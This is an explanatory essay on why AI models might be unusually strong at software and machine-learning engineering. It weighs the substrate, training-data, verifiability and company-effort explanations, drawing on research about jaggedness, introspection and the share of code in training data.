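# Why AI systems might be unusually strong or weak at software and machine-learning engineering

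## What "unusually strong at software" means

General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, do some kinds of work far better than others, and programming is one of the things they do well. Some writers have argued that this is to be expected because an AI system is itself made of software, so it should be better at programming than at, say, law or event planning. Others credit the code in the training data, the ease with which a machine can check a program, or the effort that AI companies have put into programming. Weighing these explanations takes some background on how developers make a language model, which jobs the word "software" covers, and what people are comparing when they call a model unusually strong.

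### From raw text to a working agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how strongly the parts of its neural network act on one another. Training sets these numbers in stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, so nobody writes them by hand.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA pretrained a recent model on 20 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Pretraining also takes most of the training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller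 open model from the Allen Institute for AI that took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 chips, with about 47 of those days spent on pretraining and its extensions.

The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a half-written program, but it has had no practice at completing tasks. Developers provide that practice in post-training, usually starting with worked examples for the model to imitate. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well. When a program can do the scoring, for instance by running tests on code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, divides the computing into a generator, which produces the attempts, and a trainer, which calculates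 the updates. NVIDIA's model made 16 attempts at each task, and the tasks covered mathematics, web search, office work and software engineering.

A trained model only produces text. To make it an agent, a developer wraps it in ordinary software that can act on that text. In the cycle described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as one for running commands and one for editing files. The model outputs a request for one of the tools, the surrounding software carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model as more text. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. At a company workshop, Hannah Moran of Anthropic described agents more briefly as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one such agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, which changes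 software on the user's machine. To fix a bug, an agent like this might search the files, change a line, run the tests, get an error message and change the line again.

### Software engineering, ML engineering and ML research

"Good at coding" can refer to several different jobs, and NVIDIA's account of its model happens to contain a clear case of each.

Software engineering is designing, writing, testing and maintaining programs. A typical task starts when a user reports a fault on GitHub, a site where many programmers keep their code. The engineer has to find the cause among many files, repair it and check that nothing else broke. NVIDIA collected example runs of AI agents doing this and discarded those in which the agent edited the code but never ran a test, or kept editing and testing without getting closer to a fix.

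Machine-learning (ML) engineering means building and running the code, data and experiments that train models. One example is writing a faster version of a GPU kernel that still gives the same results. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one calculation on the specialised chips that AI runs on. NVIDIA made about 100,000 practice samples of this work. For each problem, it generated several candidate kernels, rejected those that failed to compile or gave wrong results, timed the rest and kept the fastest.

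Research judgement is the ability to choose questions, experiments and results that deserve effort when no quick test can settle who is right. For example, NVIDIA's team wanted to know whether extra legal text would make a model better at law. It continued training a smaller, partly trained model on a further 100 billion tokens with legal material mixed in, and reported a rise in average accuracy from 64.6 to 74.7 on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks. Running that experiment is engineering, but picking it out of hundreds of possible experiments takes research judgement, as does trusting that a gain in a model with 30 billion weights will carry over to one with 550 billion.

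Some engineering problems offer hardly any score to go by, and an AI system that is superb at kernels could be of little help with them. When the training of Nemotron 3 Ultra became unstable, the team switched to a more precise number format to test whether low precision was the cause, but this did not fix the problem. The team also found that work had become very unevenly spread among the model's internal sub-networks, though it could report only that this seemed to accompany the instability.

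### Strong compared with what?

Someone who calls a model unusually strong at software may mean that it beats human experts, that it is better at software than at other things, or that its software skills are improving faster than its other skills. Any one of these can be true without the others. The table below gives scores for an imaginary model. Each score is how far the model is above or below the average human expert in that field, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the experts themselves vary).

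| Field | A year ago | Now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Translation | +0.9 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Contract drafting | −1.3 | −0.5 | +0.8 |

Whether the model is unusually strong at software depends on the comparison. It scores half a standard deviation above the human experts' average, which would put it ahead of about 69% of them if their scores follow a bell curve. But software is not unusual among its own skills, since it also averages +0.5 in translation and contract drafting, and it has improved less at software than in any other field.

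The argument from what AI is made of is mainly about how a model's software skills compare with its other skills. If a model has a home advantage in software, it should be noticeably better at software than at other things, whether or not it has overtaken human programmers yet. Someone defending a computer network has less use for that comparison and needs to know how the model compares with skilled human attackers.

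Whether an AI system seems unusually strong at software depends partly on which humans it is compared with. Most adults cannot program, so almost any working code generator looks exceptional next to the general population. The comparison also depends on how much time everyone gets. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison on RE-Bench, a set of ML research-engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are old now, but the reversal shows why researchers also report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability.

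### Capability profiles and jaggedness

A capability profile is a list of scores, one for each field, like the one in the table. It keeps information that a single overall score leaves out. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight cognitive abilities for several AI systems. Language and memory for facts were among the strongest, and planning of actions was among the weakest. The systems differed much more in overall level than in which abilities were relatively strong or weak. This similarity suggests looking for causes that many systems share, but it does not settle anything about software, because programming was not one of the eight abilities.

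The usual word for an uneven profile is "jagged", which goes back to a 2023 field experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues report in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave realistic business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with access to GPT-4, then the most capable model available, and some without. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more of the work, did it 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On a further task, which the researchers had picked because it lay beyond the model's abilities, 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received an introduction to writing prompts. The tasks had looked about equally hard to the consultants, so the paper describes the boundary between what AI can and cannot do as a "jagged technological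 frontier".

In that experiment, the jaggedness was in the performance of people working with AI. People have since applied the word to the models themselves, partly because of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase "jagged intelligence".

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn the metaphor into a formula. Their group, at Google DeepMind, starts from the kind of score that the invented table uses. For each task i,

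z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

where x_i is the model's result, μ_i the human average and σ_i the human standard deviation. The humans may be experts or a sample of all adults. To stop one freakish result from swamping the rest, the method cuts off every score at a limit C, for example 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the model's own scores across N tasks:

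J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)² ]

with z̄ for their average. A model equally good at everything has J = 0, and so has a model equally bad at everything.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. On a 2025 mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so z = 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41%, where the human average was 64.2% and the standard deviation 22.8 points, so z = −1.02. These two z-scores give a J of about 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro, the next model, did slightly better at mathematics and much better at the puzzles, and J fell to 0.91. Two tests are far too few to describe a model, and the paper offers these numbers only to show the method.

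For the invented model above, J has fallen from 0.93 a year ago to 0.82 now, so the model has become smoother. But J doesn't show which skill stands out. Swapping the software and translation scores would leave J the same, even though only one of the two models would be unusually strong at programming. The cut-off also hides some progress. With C = 3, J doesn't change when a model improves from three standard deviations above human programmers to ten. The full profile is therefore the better measure for questions about software in particular.

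Performance can also be jagged within a single field. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, with firm footing near each pylon and sagging planks between them. If the gaps between pylons alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the longer gaps, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, a good average on coding tests can hide weak areas, and users run into them more often than the average would suggest.

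### Four explanations and what depends on them

There are four proposed explanations for AI's lead in software, if it has one. The substrate argument is that AI should be especially good at programming because it is itself a program (a mind's substrate is what it is made of and runs on). The data explanation is that models read a great deal of code in pretraining. The verifiability explanation is that a machine can mark code right or wrong quickly and cheaply, which makes reinforcement learning work well for software. The company effort explanation is that AI companies have chosen to put more money and skilled people into coding than into other fields.

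They are not exclusive, and the boundaries between them can be blurry. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, attributes fast progress in mathematics and code to verifiability. But Toner also observes that a codebase is "literally just a bunch of text", so a user can paste the whole working context into the model. This is much harder to do with the office routines of a university finance department. The advantage comes from the form of the work, and it would help any system that reads text, however it was built.

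The answer matters for forecasts because better AI comes partly from software work. Morris and colleagues cite earlier findings that engineering is a major bottleneck in ML research. If so, a model that codes very well could speed up the development of its successors even if it has few good research ideas, provided it is strong at the tasks that cause the delays. Some people go further and expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its own remaining weaknesses. Toner is wary of assuming this and asks in what order the abilities will arrive, and how far apart. That depends partly on why AI is ahead in software. If the lead came from automatic checking, it should spread to other fields as people build checks for them, but it should not extend to research judgement. A lead that came from company effort could shift to other fields when companies change their budgets.

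The order in which AI abilities arrive is also a problem for security planners. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that dangerous capabilities may arrive before general ones, and that for this reason the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind base their triggers on specific dangerous abilities. Morris and colleagues give the example of a sudden advance in automatically finding software flaws, which could put power grids or banks at risk before their defences catch up. A planner who waits for AI to reach human level at everything would miss this risk. The opposite error is to take an excellent coding score as evidence that the same system can plan and carry out a long operation in the physical world.

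## The argument that a program is at home in code

The substrate argument is older than language models. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) sketched a general AI that engineers would design part by part, and suggested that it might overtake human programmers before it matched people at everything else. Today's systems are neural networks that learned from data, so an argument that worked for his design might not work for them.

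### A sense for code

The argument has four steps:

1. People have no inborn sense for code. Evolution gave them eyes and a large visual system, but their ancestors never had to program.
2. People therefore have to work code out by slow, general reasoning, and they are not very good at it.
3. The designers of an AI could give it a sense for code, which Yudkowsky calls a codic modality.
4. An AI with this sense might beat people at programming while its general intelligence was still below theirs.

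In its main analogy, the paper compares a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, and has to place one pixel at a time. Yudkowsky concludes only that an AI with a codic modality "may not need to wait for human-equivalent general intelligence" to win at programming, and writes elsewhere that "relatively primitive general intelligence" may be enough. He also informally calls an AI "native" to the world of programming.

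Yudkowsky argues that a sense does more than take in data, and that its main function is to pick out what stays the same. He bases this on colour vision. Daylight changes in roughly three ways: it gets brighter or dimmer, bluer in the shade, and redder when the sun is low. The eye has three types of colour receptor, just enough to correct for these changes, so a blue cup keeps looking blue all day. Three types are too few to tell every natural surface apart, since surfaces vary in about five to seven ways.

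*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) uses two programs for computing the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it, to explain the problem of designing a codic modality. A recursive program finds a number in the sequence by calling itself to find the previous two, and each of those calls does the same. An iterative program starts with 0 and 1 and keeps adding the latest two numbers in a loop. The programs look different on the page, so the designer would have to work out which features make both look like "the same piece of code". Sotala connects this to a complaint by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who wrote in 1987 that software is invisible. An architect can draw a building, but any diagram of a large program shows only a small part of it.

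Someone looking at a chess pawn from two angles sees that it is the same pawn and that it has turned. A useful sense for code would similarly have to recognize both that two programs compute the same result and that they do it differently. For example, the simplest recursive program makes 2,692,537 calls to find the Fibonacci number at position 30, while a loop needs about 30 steps. A programmer who saw only that the two programs give the same result might choose the slower one.

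Two years before the paper, Yudkowsky (2000) explained in a mailing-list post, *What is a codic cortex?*, that such a sense would see code rather than write it. If a program follows a pointer (the address of something in memory) without checking that it leads anywhere, a human reader has to find the missing check by reasoning line by line. An AI with a codic modality would notice it the way people notice an edge. Yudkowsky suggested building this perception by running each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to get a statistical picture of what the line does.

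Under this definition, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) has no sense for code, although it processes a great deal of it. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had no sense for chess either, because it evaluated positions without detecting patterns that recurred across its search. Yudkowsky held that a sense is useful only to a larger mind that can form concepts from what it perceives.

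### Why code and not law?

The first step of the argument applies to far more than programming, since people did not evolve to practise tax law, chemistry or accountancy either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He expects "big advantages" for an artificial mind with built-in support for fields that people handle with clumsy general-purpose thinking, such as engineering, computer programming and business strategy. If that is right, AI could have an edge over people in most modern professions. It would not follow that AI should be better at software than at its other work, which is the claim the substrate argument is meant to support.

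On this argument, AI would be unusually strong at code only if a sense for code were easier to build than a sense for law or business. It might be easier, because the text of a program is complete and exact, whereas much of the human visual system is devoted to reconstructing solid objects from the light that reaches the eye. But a position on a Go board is also complete and exact. Yudkowsky proposed three senses for an early AI (one for simulated billiard balls, one for Go and one for code) and ranked code as the hardest to build. He also doubted that developers could build a sense for code early in an AI's development.

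The second step has a weakness too. Yudkowsky treats the fragility of programs, which often crash after a tiny change, as a sign of how awkwardly people write them. But elsewhere in the same paper, he attributes this fragility partly to how computer chips work. A programmer who perceived code perfectly would still be writing for those chips, so the fragility of programs is little evidence that people lack a sense for code.

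People who say that AI is at home in code may also mean that an AI knows how programs work because it knows how it works itself. Or they may mean only that an AI has easy access to the work, since programmers work in text on a computer. The claims about perception, self-knowledge and access need separate tests, because any one could be true without the others.

### Whether code can be seen at a glance

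One objection to a codic modality is that code cannot be compressed in the way that sights can. The eye can treat a wall as one flat surface because each part of it is much like the next, and a missing speck of plaster makes no difference. In code, a single wrong bit can change a program's output, and a sense that ignored small details would miss it. For example, the iterative Fibonacci program starts with 0 and 1. Changing one bit can turn that 0 into a 2, and the program then produces a different sequence, 2, 1, 3, 4, 7, 11.

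The reply is that perception only has to provide a good first impression, which slower reasoning or a test can then check. An experienced programmer may immediately recognise a method for finding prime numbers but still need time to check it for mistakes. Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that a sense that handled every possible program equally well would probably be badly designed. Beyond the first layer of the retina, human vision relies on the regularities of ordinary scenes and would not work on random dots. Most programs are orderly too, because people reuse familiar structures and write code for others to read.

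This reply keeps the idea but narrows it. A sense tuned to ordinary code would be least reliable on code written to deceive, such as the entries to the Underhanded C Contest, which gave prizes for programs that looked innocent but did something harmful. An AI made of software also faces the same limit as people in analyzing programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

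### Whether programming needs general intelligence

Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, a blog essay from late 2009, argues that the idea of a special organ for programming is improbable. The essay has no byline, but J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, very probably wrote it. Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as president of the institute in 2009 and 2010. The writer of a neighbouring post on the institute's blog refers to *Beyond AI* as his own book, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. J. Storrs “Josh” Hall* credits that book to Hall.

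The essay calls programming "AI-complete", meaning that a machine would need general intelligence to do it properly. Someone who writes a payroll program has to understand pay, and someone who simulates the weather has to understand weather. According to the essay, computers are much faster than people at the bookkeeping in programming, but this advantage does not extend to the hard part, which is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program is about.

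The essay's historical evidence comes from automatic programming, a branch of AI active until the early 1980s. Researchers wanted to give a computer the same description of a job that they would give a human developer and have it write the program. According to an account the essay quotes, the field failed because nobody could get a computer to understand ordinary language without first solving general intelligence.

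Computers became good at writing programs from ordinary descriptions after language models had learned to handle ordinary language, and nobody had to build a separate component for code first. In this respect, events followed the essay's diagnosis more closely than Yudkowsky's account.

But the essay also relies on programming being among the hardest things people do, and difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines. Deep Blue became better than any human at chess while understanding nothing else. Programming also involves separate skills, so a system might be excellent at turning a clear description into working code and much worse at deciding what to build. AI systems now prove important new theorems, so conceptual work as a whole is not closed to machines.

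The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because Yudkowsky never claimed that a sense for code would be enough without broader intelligence. They disagree about how much general intelligence a good programmer needs, which probably depends on the job. A programmer needs little knowledge of the outside world to speed up a GPU kernel, but a lot to build a hospital's booking system.

The Foresight Institute essay also points out that the human programmers in any comparison keep improving, mostly by inventing better ideas. Its author began by punching programs into paper cards and could later do in a few lines what had once filled a box of cards. Much of that progress came from better programming languages, which spared people the low-level detail that a codic modality was supposed to help with.

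### What changed with trained neural networks

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky lists what networks of neurons do well and what computer hardware does well. He expected the builders of an AI to start with the strengths of a computer and work hard to add those of a brain. With language models, the order was reversed. The table shows some items from each list and how an agent built on a language model gets them.

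| Strength | Yudkowsky's list | Source in a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completing partial patterns | Neurons | Training |
| Recognising similarity and repetition | Neurons | Training |
| Exact record of a program's steps | Computers | Running a debugger |
| Storing data without loss | Computers | Saving a file |
| Very precise calculation | Computers | Writing and running code |

A language model runs on chips that follow their instructions exactly, but this exactness doesn't carry over to the model's answers. The chips can perform trillions of operations without a fault while the model gets a long multiplication wrong. Yudkowsky warned against expecting the exactness to carry over. In his view, calling a real AI a computer program would be like calling a person a cell, because what matters about a mind happens at a much higher level than its smallest parts. He also notes that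 changing a random bit in a running program does much more damage than a similar disturbance in a neural network.

Language models were not designed with a codic modality, and their hardware doesn't supply one, but they may have learned something like it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) looked for recurring patterns of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. One pattern appeared when the model read code with mistakes in it, in several programming languages, but not when it read spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers strengthened this pattern while the model was reading correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they suppressed it, the model continued faulty code as though the code would run normally.

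This is quite close to the missing check that stands out like an edge. Language models also resemble Yudkowsky's proposal in how they read. They process all the text they are given together, up to a limit, whereas a person reads a few words at a time. But they write one token after another, rather like the blind painter with the pixels.

The evidence for a learned sense has limits. One pattern of activity does not show that the model perceives code better than people do, since good programmers also spot mistakes at a glance. Success on a task that once seemed to require such a sense is also weak evidence. For example, a stack is a store from which a program always takes the newest item first, and a programmer can build one in at least two ways. In 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that no AI could work out for itself what two such versions have in common. Language models now explain this easily, but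 many textbooks that are probably in their training data explain it too.

If a model acquired its feel for code by reading code, the same network could acquire a feel for contracts by reading contracts, and a biological brain that could read as much might acquire both. A model may still have a special perception of code, but it would come from training rather than from being a program.

### Whether a model knows its own workings

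People are made of cells, but nobody is born knowing biology. Scientists discovered cells with microscopes, and being made of cells doesn't teach a surgeon how to operate. The Foresight Institute essay argues similarly that the average person knows nothing about how human intelligence works, so an AI could be as intelligent as an average person and know nothing about how AI works.

The comparison is imperfect because software is easier to inspect than a body. Yudkowsky observes that people can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons, and he expected artificial minds to have much better access to their own workings. A developer could let an AI agent open the files that contain its weights, but a human engineer can open the same files and will find billions of unlabeled numbers. Being the system in question is an advantage only if it gives the model information about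 itself that an outsider with the same files would not have.

Several experiments in 2025 tested whether models have such a view. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models about language, for example whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared each model's answers with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences themselves. If a model has an inside view, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The researchers found no evidence of this.

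A model's description of its own method can also be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing. A programmer who relied on it would have looked for an algorithm the model did not use.

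*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) reports more encouraging results. Lindsey recorded the network activity that went with an idea, such as text in capital letters, then added that activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, the model reported something to do with loudness or shouting. It did so before the idea had appeared in anything it had written, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own words.

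Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the idea in about 20% of attempts. The model missed the added signal when it was too weak and gave confused answers when it was too strong. Opus 4.1 was among the most capable models in the study and among the best at this task, so the ability may improve as models do. The experiment is good evidence that some models can detect some of their own internal states, though unreliably.

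Even reliable introspection would be of little use for most software. A model could notice that an idea is active without knowing how its network produced it, and neither kind of knowledge would help it find a fault in a payroll system. Self-knowledge is more likely to be useful in ML research, where the object of study is a neural network. But a model that helps to develop its successor is working on a different network with its own weights. To find out why that network's training has become unstable, the model has to run experiments and read measurements, as a human researcher would.

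### Work that stays on the computer

The claim about access is more modest and easier to defend. A coding agent can read the files, change them, run the program and see the result without leaving the computer. An agent that had to repair a boiler would need someone to describe the boiler, turn the valves and report what happened. Toner made a similar point when comparing a codebase with a finance department's routines.

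This advantage comes from the job and doesn't depend on what the worker is made of. A human who could communicate only by typing would also find programming much easier than plumbing. If access makes AI strong at software, AI should also be strong at other text-based work, including translation and much of law. It should be weaker at the parts of software engineering that can't be done through text alone, such as finding out what a hospital's nurses need from a new system or testing a program that controls a factory machine.

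Programming and contract drafting both produce text, but a program also takes effect on the computer. A programmer can often run a new function within seconds, while a lawyer may have to wait years for a dispute to show whether a clause works.

Access also gives a language model back many of the strengths that the table lists for computers. A model would do badly if it tried to follow the 2,692,537 calls of the recursive Fibonacci program by writing them all out, but it can run a profiler, a tool that counts the calls and reports the total as a line of text. This is the bookkeeping advantage that the Foresight Institute essay concedes to machines. Human programmers use the same tools, but they read the output more slowly and get tired of it.

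Yudkowsky counted freedom from boredom among the advantages of computer programs. The essay replies that any intelligent mind would probably get bored, and would respond to a repetitive job by building a machine to do it. Whether or not they get bored, coding agents can do this by writing a short script when a job involves the same change in hundreds of files. The method is just as useful to an agent analysing survey results or checking the loads on a bridge, as long as the data are on the computer and the right tools exist.

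## Training data and where AI companies put their effort

The amount of code in the training data might explain why AI systems would be unusually strong at programming. Easy access to text cannot explain this by itself, because it also helps with translation and contract drafting. If the data explanation is right, models should be strong in common programming languages and ordinary projects, and weaker where there are few public examples.

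### How much code goes into training

AI developers train their models on widely differing amounts of code. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an earlier model in the same family as Olmo 3, lists 83 billion tokens of code in a training mixture of about 3.9 trillion tokens. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI used about a hundred times as much code to train its first openly available model.

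The table adds figures from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and from Ettinger and colleagues. Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen body of data. Token counts marked "about" are the size of the stage multiplied by its share of code.

| Model and stage | All tokens | Code tokens | Code share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, pretraining | 3.9 trillion | 83 billion | 2.1% |
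| A.X K2, first stage | 6.4 trillion | about 550 billion | 8.6% |
| A.X K2, second stage | 1.4 trillion | about 260 billion | 18.8% |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 100 billion | 10 billion | 10.0% |
| Beam, pretraining | 23.8 trillion | 8.4 trillion | 35.5% |
| Beam, first midtraining stage | 850 billion | about 380 billion | 45% |

Other open models fall inside this range. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives code shares of 6.1% for Marin, 7.1% for the main pretraining of Olmo 3 and 12% for SmolLM3. The figures are only roughly comparable, since a web page about programming may count as code in one report and as web text in another.

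When code makes up a large share of training data, that is mostly the developer's choice. Reflection sorted its web pages by subject, and pages of code made up only about 2% of the text, excluding non-English pages. It then added source files from code repositories and filtered ordinary English pages much more harshly than code. This raised code to about 27% of the distinct tokens in the mixture. Code's share of the tokens used in training was higher, at 35.5%, because Reflection trained on the average piece of code 2.3 times and the average English web page 1.5 times. The explanation based on training data therefore overlaps with the one based on company effort.

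Outsiders cannot do this calculation for most models. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 openly available models against 24 criteria. Only three models met the criterion on how the training data divides among domains, and none of those three was among the 27 whose developers released little beyond the weights. The criteria are strict, so a developer can publish part of the breakdown and still fail. The audit did not cover closed models, but the paper cites earlier research that found OpenAI had become less open about how it develops its models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how much of their current models' training data is code, so the data explanation is hardest to check for the models that program best.

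### Records of how software gets made

Public repositories contain records of how programs were changed, as well as the finished programs. Programmers usually propose changes to a shared project through a pull request, which others can discuss before accepting it. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) points out that a pull request can link a description of the problem to the change that solved it, along with tests and reviewers' comments. If the first attempt was wrong, the pull request often includes the later corrections too.

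In *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, Haldar argues that the web documents all of a programmer's work, including debugging, code review and reports on what went wrong. In fields such as drug discovery and manufacturing, much of the daily practice exists only in experts' heads, and they may struggle to put it into words. Haldar offers no measurements, but the contrast is plausible, since chemistry papers, for example, report the reactions that worked and seldom the failed attempts.

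The record of programming is also incomplete. A pull request shows which files a programmer changed, but not how they found those files or what they learned from failed tests. Some notes attached to changes are just "fix" or "update". *daVinci-Dev* used a language model to rewrite these notes, then arranged each pull request in the order an agent would work, with the relevant files before the edits.

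In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested how much these records help. They collected 12.1 million pull requests and combined them with whole repositories, change histories and automatic build logs. Recorded runs of AI agents at work made up 10% of the mixture. The team midtrained one copy of a model on 100 billion tokens of the full mixture and another on a version without the agent runs. A third copy had no midtraining. All three then went through the same fine-tuning on worked examples.

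On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub problems for the model to fix, the copy with no midtraining solved 59.7%, the copy midtrained without agent runs solved 60.5%, and the copy midtrained on the full mixture solved 63.5%. So the human records alone added less than one percentage point, and most of the improvement came from text that AI agents had produced.

This supports the data explanation less than one might expect from 12 million pull requests. But the experiment measured how much extra records helped a model that had already read a lot of code, and the fine-tuning that followed was aimed at agent work. It doesn't show how well a model would program if it had never seen a bug report. Singhal and colleagues also kept the human records as most of their training mixture, partly because they helped the model track how a file changes over time.

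The recorded agent runs are training data, but they exist because companies set agents to work on programming tasks and saved the results. A company could make similar recordings of agents doing accounts or planning events if it had realistic environments for them to practise in.

### Law and medicine leave long records too

Law and medicine are an obvious problem for the data explanation. Courts publish reasoned judgments, and appeal courts publish corrections to them. Medicine has textbooks, treatment guidelines and detailed case reports. If a large written record were enough, AI should be about as strong in these fields as in software.

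Programming may have an advantage over law and medicine because so much of its public record connects a problem, an attempt and a result. In law and medicine, the conclusions are published but the work behind them stays private. A court's judgment explains why one side won, but the contract drafts, negotiations and advice to the client stay in confidential files. Hospitals also keep patients' notes private.

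That answer keeps the data explanation but narrows it. It also suggests that the advantage could shrink, because developers can generate some of the missing text. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the legal material that raised NVIDIA's model by ten points on LegalBench was synthetic. Scientific papers tend to skip intermediate steps, so Reflection's team turned derivations into self-contained problems that made the steps explicit. Synthetic text cannot supply facts that nobody recorded, such as how a particular negotiation went, but the LegalBench result suggests that developers can make a field's existing writing much more useful to a model.

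### Rare languages and private code

The data explanation predicts uneven results within programming too. Python appears in a huge number of public projects and some languages in very few, so a model that learned to program by reading should do worse in the rare ones. The substrate argument gives no obvious reason for such a drop, because programs in every language end up as instructions for the same kinds of chip.

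NVIDIA's results give a mild version of this test. SWE-bench Verified uses Python projects, and SWE-bench Multilingual uses projects in other languages. In the team's longer experiment, a model with no midtraining solved 60.7% of the Python problems and 55.8% of the others, a gap of 4.9 points. After 500 billion tokens of midtraining, the scores were 64.5% and 62.8%, a gap of 1.7 points. Most of the gain in Python came in the first 100 billion tokens, while the other languages kept improving to the end. We would expect this pattern if the model had already trained on plenty of Python and was still catching up in other languages.

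The two tests contain different problems, so some of the original gap may have come from difficulty. The other languages also aren't rare, since they include Java and Go. For a stricter test, researchers could set the same problems in Python and in a language with few public programs. Companies can also reduce the shortage. Singhal and colleagues used repositories in 14 languages, and they report that Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on repositories in 370.

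Private code can be unfamiliar to a model even when it is written in a common language such as Python, because it may rely on internal libraries and customs that no public page describes. The closest evidence comes from *daVinci-Dev*, which removed every pull request belonging to the projects in SWE-bench Verified before training. Its larger model still solved 58.5% of the benchmark's problems, which suggests that a model can apply what it has learned to projects left out of that training. But those projects are public, and the model may have read their code in pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about code that has never left a company.

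A coding agent can make up some of the difference by reading the private files before it changes them, but it can't read what the staff never wrote down. For example, perhaps only two employees know that an old payment system must stay on because one customer still depends on it. The agent is then in the same position as a new employee who has nobody to ask.

### Methods that AI companies keep secret

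The code that leading companies use for ML engineering is especially private. Thousands of programs that train small neural networks are public, but the best methods for training the largest ones are trade secrets. If models are better at work that is well represented in their training data, they should be weaker at ML engineering of this kind than at ordinary programming. The substrate argument implies the opposite, because the models are themselves neural networks.

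Some of this knowledge is public, but Singhal and colleagues write that company reports usually describe midtraining in general terms and rarely explain how the developers built, filtered and weighted the data. They found that quick measurements taken after midtraining did not reliably predict how good the model would be after post-training, so they judged each recipe by running a short, fixed round of fine-tuning.

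Reflection's engineers found that they could learn little about the full-sized model from experiments on models with fewer than half a billion active parameters (the weights used to process each token). When they compared two training methods, they treated a difference of less than 5% in computing efficiency as noise. Rules like these are easy to follow once stated, but finding them takes many expensive training runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* and NVIDIA's paper both appeared in the autumn of 2026, too late to be in the training data of a model trained that summer.

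The weakness may be smaller inside the companies. An agent working at an AI company can read the company's internal code and notes on past experiments, and the company can train its next model on them. Secrecy also holds back human engineers elsewhere, so an AI could be worse at frontier ML engineering than a leading company's staff and still be better than most programmers.

### Why companies aim at code

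Companies have several reasons to work harder on programming than on other fields. The most direct is that programmers are expensive and businesses will pay for tools that save their time. Another is that the people who build models are programmers. Haldar points out that they are the first to use a better coding model, find its faults in their own work and can act on what they find. Lawyers and nurses don't have the same chance to improve the models they use. Some companies also want AI to do AI research, for which it would have to write and run its own experiments. OpenAI has made an automated researcher a public goal.

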